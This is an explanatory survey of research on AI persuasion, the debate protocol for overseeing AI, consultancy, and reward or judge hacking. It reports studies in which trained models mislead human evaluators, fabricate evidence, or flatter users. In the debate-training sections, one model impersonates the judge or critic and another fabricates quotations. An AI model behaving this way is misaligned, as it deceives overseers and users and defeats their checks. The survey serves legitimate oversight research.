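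Studies with simulated learners show a related mismatch. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models as tutors, using an AI-driven learner that keeps a record of which concepts it has understood. For simulated novices, DeepSeek V4 produced the largest gain in knowledge, 15.5 against 13.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but an AI rater gave its conversations 6.50 out of 10 and Gemini's 8.39. Across all nine models, knowledge gain and rating correlate at only about 0.2. DeepSeek's explanations also put the simulated novices under more strain, so a rater who cares about comfort has a reason to prefer Gemini. The simulation agreed with real users on about three-quarters of the clear differences between tutors, so these results are only suggestive.

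#### Who misjudges their own understanding

People who know least may be the worst judges of how informed they are. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) asked viewers of explainer videos how well they understood the material and then tested them. The lowest-scoring quarter overrated their understanding most, while the top quarter slightly underrated theirs. Sorting people by test score exaggerates this pattern, because the bottom group includes some who knew the material but scored badly by chance. Demanding exercises after the video seemed to make self-assessments more accurate, which is harder to explain by chance.

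A chatbot can also help people judge what they know. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave California voters either a chatbot based on the official voter guide for the November 2024 ballot measures or a conventional digital version of the guide. The chatbot's users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident.

### How rarely persuasion studies test knowledge

None of the large persuasion experiments in the previous section tested what participants knew afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they had learned, and *Just the Facts* measured belief in one theory. These studies can show that an AI seemed informative and changed minds, but not whether people left with more correct facts than they started with.

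Studies outside persuasion research also often rely on self-reports instead of tests. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) evaluated a voting advice chatbot by asking users whether they had "gained more understanding of the political landscape". The typical answer was 5 out of 7. Daily chatbot users had more than twice the odds of reporting a higher gain compared with people who rarely or never used chatbots, but this may reflect their liking for chatbots as much as what they learned.

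Researchers have reasons to avoid knowledge tests. *Search or Chat?* (2026), which compared chatbots with search engines on debated topics, left out a quiz because seeing the questions beforehand could change what participants looked for, and because objective questions about a contested topic are hard to write. Participants instead listed arguments before and after the task, to count the new ones. Most did not repeat their earlier arguments in the second list, so the planned before-and-after score was meaningless.

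The studies that do test political knowledge are mostly reassuring, but they use the AI for a different task. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, had Americans look up crime rates or vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no internet access and were confident in what they had learned. People who used Google learned about as much and were about as confident. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found much the same in the UK. Participants rated true and false statements about four political issues, researched two of the issues with a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the statements again. Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost the same amount with either tool. According to the UK AI Security Institute's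 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this held even when the researchers told the chatbot to be more persuasive.

That last result seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where a persuasive AI moved people towards false beliefs as easily as away from them. The instructions probably account for much of the difference. Users in the UK study set out to research an issue and could steer the conversation with their own questions, whereas Costello and colleagues gave the AI one side to defend and, in most of their experiments, let it make up evidence. The studies also measured different things. A person can learn several correct facts and still reach a false conclusion, as the accurate but misleading conversations in Study 3 suggest, and that person would count as better informed on a quiz that tested only the facts.

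## Does setting two AIs against each other make the more persuasive answer the true one?

In the conspiracy experiments, one AI argued one side, and nobody was there to point out anything it left out or made up. In the debate protocol, two equally skilled AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Their game has five steps:

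1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge's verdict therefore determines the debaters' entire reward. Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing", which combines informativeness and truth in one question. The later experiments, which used questions with known answers, asked judges only which answer was correct.

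"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change their mind after each statement, and the debate stops when one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind again. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bali beats Alaska.

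The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who exposes the lie, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can establish whether the claim holds in a given setting.

### How a short debate can settle a long question

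A debate follows only one line of argument, but each debater chooses the points where the other is weakest. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime and whether Alice's sums add up.

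Irving and colleagues express this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge who can do only a reasonable (polynomial) amount of work can supervise problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check, by checking a single AI's answers. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can supervise every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy because real judges make mistakes and real debaters don't play perfectly.

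Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two agents took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, each trying to make the classifier name a different digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues note that debate fails without this protection, since arguing about a coin toss is useless if the judge never sees it.

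### Why researchers compare debate with consultancy

A judge might do well after a debate only because of the information they received, not because the experts disagreed. To separate the two effects, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A coin toss decides whether a single expert, the consultant, argues for the right or the wrong answer, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues gave the consultant twice a debater's word limit so that judges could receive as much text as in a debate.

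The consultant is thus like the advocate described earlier, whose side has nothing to do with the facts. If a judge believes every consultant, exactly half of the judge's answers will be right. Any accuracy above that comes from the judge's own knowledge or from noticing when a consultant's case is weak. The remaining difference between consultancy and debate is the effect of having an opponent.

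Michael and colleagues call consultancy a worst-case version of training on human feedback, in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones and the model learns to sound truthful. Consultants defend the true answer only half the time, and real models are usually right more often than that, so consultancy is easier for debate to beat than an ordinary AI adviser would be. Some later experiments therefore used open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend.

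### The early experiments

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates with human debaters and judges. Their questions came from QuALITY, a collection of difficult reading-comprehension questions about long texts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither format significantly improved judges' accuracy.

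Michael and colleagues used the same collection but hid the text from the judge. Their 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's debate team, argued and judged questions about science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software highlighted as genuine. The judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability they gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds they asked for. The first term is a proper scoring rule, and the second discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen the whole story.

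Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, even though consultants showed them more of the story (5.8% of its text, against 3.5% in debates). Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent would have had a strong reason to quote that evidence.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage. GPT-4 chose poor quotations and often repeated them. It defended wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges were more accurate with a dishonest GPT-4 consultant (87%) than with an honest one (74%).

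Khan, Hughes and colleagues obtained the first clear success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their main debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo that could read the story and quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Debates and consultancies each had three rounds and a 900-word limit.

| Experts and judges | Judge alone | After consultancy | After debate |
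|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human experts, human judges | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 experts, human judges | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI experts, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI experts, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive without using the correct answers. In their main method, a model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The researchers rated 20 debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, where a debater rated *E*₁ beats one rated *E*₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)). Each debater received one rating for defending the right answer and another for defending the wrong one. The rating for defending the right answer was higher, and the gap grew as debaters became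 more persuasive overall. Judges were also more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive debater argued against each other.

In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. When two copies of the same model debate, their general skill at persuasion cancels out. Judge accuracy equals the win rate of the copy with the right answer, so it measures any extra advantage from defending the truth. A consultant has no opponent to offset its skill, so as it becomes more persuasive, it also gets better at convincing judges of the wrong answers it defends half the time.

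### What hiding the text contributes

Hiding the story gives debate two advantages it may lack elsewhere. Judges start with almost no way to answer, so any relevant quotation helps them, and verified quotations prevent a debater from inventing evidence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verification, a debater with the wrong answer could make up an alternative story that the judge could not check.

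An AI judge was right 48% of the time when it saw only the question, 76% when it read a debate, and 92.5% when it could read the story itself. Debate therefore closed about three-fifths of the gap that hiding the story created. That makes debate a good way to find the relevant passages in a long text, but the result doesn't show whether it helps with questions that are difficult because the reasoning is hard.

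Kenton and colleagues tested this with nine tasks and hid a text from the judge in only three. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It clearly improved on the judge answering alone only where the text was hidden, and gave little or no advantage elsewhere. Even on the hidden-text tasks, a judge who could read the text did at least as well without a debate.

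Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose its side, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. In open consultancy, the consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. A reward based on those verdicts would reinforce the model's existing mistakes. In open debate, an opponent argued for the other answer. Judges then did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the first debater had chosen correctly, but much better when it had chosen incorrectly.

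One possible reason for the weak results is that developers mostly train models to answer questions, so the models are unfamiliar with judging debates. This explanation would not apply to human judges, whom Kenton and colleagues did not test.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people often have prior opinions, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, then discussed them with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. All the AIs had reference sources to cite.

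In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. For example, a participant who believed that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft would read a debate about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research into them. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges could not read any source text. Of the 507 participants across five experiments, 92 took part in the basic debate and 80 in the consultancy.

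| Judges | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream views | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: sceptics | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: all judges | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate finished 15.2 points ahead of consultancy for mainstream judges and 4.7 points ahead for sceptics, though the smaller lead could be due to chance. Debate improved both groups by 7 points, so the difference came from how they responded to consultants. Sceptics may simply be harder to talk out of an opinion. Among judges who started with the right answer and heard a consultant argue for a wrong one, 60.9% of sceptics kept the right answer, compared with only 39.5% of mainstream judges.

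Consultancy also left people overconfident. Rahman and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.335 after consultancy, about as bad as the credulous judge's in the earlier example. After debate it was 0.231, slightly better than always answering 50%. In Carro and colleagues' study, average confidence after consultancy rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 while accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy improved. A developer who chose the protocol that made judges feel more certain would therefore have picked consultancy, even though it didn't make them more accurate.

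Of the 92 people in Carro and colleagues' basic debate, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. This is good evidence that the debate moved people towards the truth. But only 57.6% ended with the right answer, which is not far above guessing, and with 92 people the margin of error is about 10 points. The debate group also happened to start 10 points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Debate's 9-point lead in final accuracy is within its margin of error, and its 19-point lead in improvement is slightly outside its own.

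The contrast with the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported fits the hidden-text explanation. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no verified quotations to offer, so judges had to choose between two confident accounts without being able to check either.

### Juries

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They put together 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 62.5% of groups after the debate, up from 43.1% before it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised the figure to 65.3%, the highest in the study.

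Simple arithmetic can explain most of this. In the three experiments these judges came from, about 59% of people were right after reading the debate. If three such people err independently, their majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is about 63% for *p* = 0.59. Weighting votes by confidence then improved the outcome for a net two groups out of 72, too few to show that it beats an ordinary vote. Weighting is still a reasonable idea, because judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time.

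Discussion did not make human judges more accurate. In the groups that talked for three to ten minutes after the debate, 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Discussion among AI judges could do harm. Carro and colleagues built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed each copy to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. In panels of three, minority judges gave in to the majority 25.8% of the time when they had the right answer, but only 17.7% of the time when they had the wrong one. This happened even though the judges who were right had reported more confidence.

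The reverse happened in panels that mixed different models and personas, where wrong judges gave way more often than right ones. The difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically clear for panels of seven but not for panels of three. The finding also depends on beliefs that the researchers told models to hold, and a model may defend a false belief because it was instructed to. The more dependable lesson for an oversight protocol is that several copies of one model make a poor panel, because they can share the same error.

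### When a second AI helps an AI judge

Debate did not reliably help single AI judges in the same study. When Carro and colleagues assigned the judges no beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges could probably answer many of the questions from their training alone, so a debate could add less and had more chance to mislead them.

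In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give a more specific account of when debate works. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge had access to all the information, and neither AI had to defend a wrong answer. One AI, the proposer, gave a solution and argued for it. A second, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

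They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. It is high only if the judge recognises both kinds well. For each kind, F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the judge's labels of that kind that are right and *R* is the share of solutions of that kind that the judge labels correctly.

| Debaters and judge | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
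|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge stopped checking. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the consultancy verdicts it got right. With a critic present, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The critic's advantage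 and the judge's checking also always occurred together, so the study cannot show which matters more.

Where debate helped, it cut the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 points. Such approvals do the most damage in training because they teach the model to produce more solutions like the wrong ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of rebuttal did not affect the verdicts. Adding a second consultant to argue for the proposer's side did not bring the same benefit in the programming tests, so the gain did not come simply from giving the judge more text.

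These results are difficult to reconcile with the idea that truth emerges as the two sides answer each other. In this setting, the help came from a competent second opinion and a judge willing to test it.

### Do AI systems argue better for what they believe?

In most of these experiments, lying means defending an answer that the researchers know to be wrong, regardless of the debater's own view. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied the other sense of lying, arguing against one's own view, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, questions about moral dilemmas and contested opinions, and kept 145 that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

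All four models won more often when they defended the position they had already expressed. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments without being told which side the model favoured, it rated the ones that went against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. As in San Francisco, the higher-rated arguments were not the ones that persuaded the judge.

The result gives some support to the claim that lying is harder, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. The judge picked the same side of a given question in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing. AI models have similar training, so the judge probably shared many of the debaters' opinions, and a debater defending its own view would often have been defending the judge's view too. These questions also have no correct answers. If the advantage comes from sincerity, a model would have the same advantage when defending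 a false view it sincerely held.

When debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second, so researchers often have both sides write at the same time and then show the judge their arguments in both orders.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob can always say which half of the range is wrong because he can count the primes himself. Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, but real debaters have limits. A dishonest debater can exploit those limits by making a long argument with an error that neither side can find in time, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, in work with human debaters.

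Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest opponent knows the conclusion is false but cannot find the error. If the rules let the opponent challenge one step, it has a 99% chance of choosing a sound one. The judge checks that step, finds nothing wrong, and sides with the dishonest debater. The judge cannot tell an honest debater who is unable to find the flaw from a dishonest one who is pretending there is a flaw. Judges could reject every argument this long, but they would then also reject true conclusions that need 100 steps.

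*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses part of the difficulty. The original theory could require the honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps, which roughly doubles with each small increase in the size of the problem. In the paper's protocols, the honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater has exponentially more computing power. But the honest debater must still be able to carry out the relevant reasoning, so the protocols do not help when the dishonest debater chooses an argument that the honest one cannot check.

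The same three researchers addressed that case in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the faulty one. The prover then disputes one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something the judge can check.

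In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. If the prover doesn't know where the error is either, it cannot show that any of these estimates is wrong. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the prover has not established its conclusion. A dishonest prover that does know where the error is gains nothing by pointing to it.

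The protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, but only if the true answer has a stable supporting argument, meaning one whose conclusion hardly changes when the estimates for its steps change slightly. An honest argument with 100 indispensable steps would fail this test, since lowering the estimate for each step from 100% to 99% would lower the estimate for the conclusion from 100% to 37%. An argument with several independent lines of support would be more likely to pass. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter have a stable argument. Like other forms of debate, the protocol also needs judges who are right about the smallest claims, and training that leads the debaters to the best strategies.

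None of the experiments with human judges tested this objection. The debaters in the reading-comprehension studies could read the whole story, and most of the other topics were simple factual questions, so an honest debater could usually find the flaw in a false case. Michael and colleagues add that their human debaters may have missed the best dishonest strategies, which debaters trained to win would have more opportunity to discover.

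## What happens when an AI is trained on the judge's verdict?

The AI debaters described so far were not trained on the judge's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a judge scores several of the model's answers to a question, and training makes answers like the best-scored ones more likely. The process then repeats.

People are too slow to judge every answer, so developers usually replace them with a reward model that predicts human judgements, or with an AI judge. Judge hacking means getting a higher score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. It can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces any behaviour that earns approval.

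### Why approval and correctness come apart

Suppose that 50% of a model's answers are correct, 40% are plainly wrong and 10% are wrong but plausible. The judge approves 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 90% of the plausible wrong ones, which read more smoothly. In each round, training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%.

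| Rounds of training | Correct | Wrong but plausible | Approved by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 53% |
| 2 | 79% | 20% | 81% |
| 10 | 61% | 39% | 84% |
| 20 | 32% | 68% | 87% |

Training helps at first because it removes the plainly wrong answers. After that, approval can rise only if plausible wrong answers replace correct ones. The judge's standards stay the same, but its accuracy falls from 77% to 33% because the model mostly produces the kind of answer this judge gets wrong. A developer who saw only the last column would think the model was still improving.

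Random mistakes would do less harm than systematic ones, where the judge reliably approves some recognisable kind of wrong answer. If the judge approved 80% of correct answers and 20% of every kind of wrong answer, each round of training would still favour the correct ones.

AI judges make systematic errors, often by being too lenient. *OSReward* (2026) tested whether AI judges could tell if another AI had completed a task on a computer. Two-thirds of all errors were accepting an incomplete task as a success, which was also every judge's most common error. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the three best small judges' errors were approvals of a wrong answer. Stronger judges have weaker biases, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges it tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places.

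### Training that made wrong answers more convincing to people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first clear demonstration that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can raise human judges' approval of a model's answers without making those answers more correct.

The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-option reading question from QuALITY and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases.

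People judged the models before and after training, but the rewards during training were automated. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One predicted the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, and the other predicted people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

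| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted | Verdicts that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific verdicts | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. On programming and on reading with general preferences, mistaken verdicts rose about as much as approval, as one would expect if the extra approvals went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, mistaken verdicts rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6.0. If correctness stayed constant, people must also have rejected more correct answers, which would account for roughly a third of the additional mistakes.

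The evaluators were as careful with the trained model as with the original. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators' error rates rose, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues also used the same method to train models on true correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The likely cause was therefore the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

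The trained reading model still made up evidence, but the made-up evidence was more relevant and the model's arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that people struggled to follow, so they relied on running tests. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the problem's full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed at least one of the evaluator's tests.

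The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The programming reward was unusually easy to satisfy with a wrong program. The reading result is more worrying because that experiment used a common kind of reward model. Later training experiments, which mostly used AI judges, found the same divergence in some settings and rising accuracy in others.

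### When users reward flattery

Flattery is another systematic error that ratings can reinforce. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because its answers were too flattering. OpenAI explained that, among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, users who tried the update had seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

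Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that human evaluators often favour flattering or persuasive responses over truthful ones. They cite this as background and did not test flattery. The higher ratings for the conspiracy-promoting AI are consistent with this tendency, though novelty may explain them better.

A related weakness of AI judges is their tendency to agree with whoever is addressing them. In Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an unmodified GPT-4 Turbo judge sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. A model trained to persuade such a judge would start with a large advantage unrelated to whether its answers were true.

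### Training debaters to win

Arnesen and colleagues first corrected that bias by training the judge on human verdicts from earlier debates. They then trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters through self-play, in which it debated QuALITY questions against copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each one and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in its side. They also trained a consultant to persuade the same judge without an opponent.

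Both models became more persuasive. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the consultant's success rate rose from 36% to 50%. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate when they read debates between trained debaters, but no more accurate with a trained consultant.

After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' success also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge not used in their training. Across versions of the debater, win rates under the training judge and GPT-4o correlated at 0.98. The correlation was 0.51 for the consultant, which had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge.

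Rebuttal added little to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant. Accuracy rose to 72% when the researchers averaged a judge's verdicts on two consultants for opposite answers, and to 75% when the judge read both consultants together. Full debate reached 77%. Hearing both sides accounted for about 7 points of debate's 9-point gain over a single consultant, even though the consultants never saw each other's arguments. As in the earlier reading experiments, the judge could not see the story, so any additional quotation was likely to help.

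### Adding an opponent to reinforcement learning

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent can prevent judge hacking on a task where nothing is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The feedback came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed fixed throughout. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress.

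In the single-player baseline, the model, called Alice, wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate, the same model also played a critic, Bob, who read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. A third set-up rewarded Alice for matching the known answer, to show how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

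In the baseline, as in the worked example, reward kept rising while accuracy rose and then fell. Alice began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, doing so in about 90% of cases 30% of the way through training and in nearly all cases by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the truth:

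MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN are the numbers of correct solutions the judge approves and wrong ones it rejects, while FP and FN are the numbers of wrong solutions it approves and correct ones it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. In the worked example, it would fall from 0.54 to −0.14 over 20 rounds. The coefficient fell steadily in the single-player baseline but stayed stable for much longer under debate, where accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing.

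#### What "45% of the gap" means

Performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between a weak training method and an ideal one that a new method closes. At their best, models reached 72.63% accuracy when trained on the AI judge alone, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with the known answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The gain itself is only about two percentage points, and the percentage is sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of its estimated range, the same gain would count as 66%.

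The stability after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer who needs an AI judge usually has no known answers and can't tell when accuracy starts to fall. With known answers, the developer could stop training the baseline at its best point.

Some of that stability may come from gentler training. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could have delayed judge hacking even without a critic. The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This judge held up worst with Alice alone, better with Bob's critique, and best when Alice could also reply to Bob. Slower learning is less likely to explain that pattern. When Alice could reply, the weakened judge's accuracy nearly matched the normal judge's accuracy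 with a critique alone.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and peak accuracy returned to about its usual level, probably because a correct solution was easier to defend. They did not test a motive acquired in earlier training, which is much harder to override than an instruction.

Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions sped up judge hacking, and requiring Alice to write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Judge hacking may also generalize more easily than mathematical skill, because a trick that fools the judge once can work on almost any question. With only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on known answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, while the model trained on the judge's verdicts kept more of its reward on new problems.

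### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic hacked the judge as well. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The successful runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without some such restriction. But the limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

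Even within the limit, Bob did not become honest. He was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on Alice losing. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did. He pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped, but he also complained about ambiguous wording, used capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. Against the weakened judge, he regularly made up quotations.

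Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that this is tolerable because developers would discard Bob's part after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence attorney, who must argue the case whatever the truth. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the same model plays both Alice and Bob. It keeps what it learned from writing Bob's text even after that text is discarded, and the experiments did not test whether a habit of bluffing affects its behaviour elsewhere.

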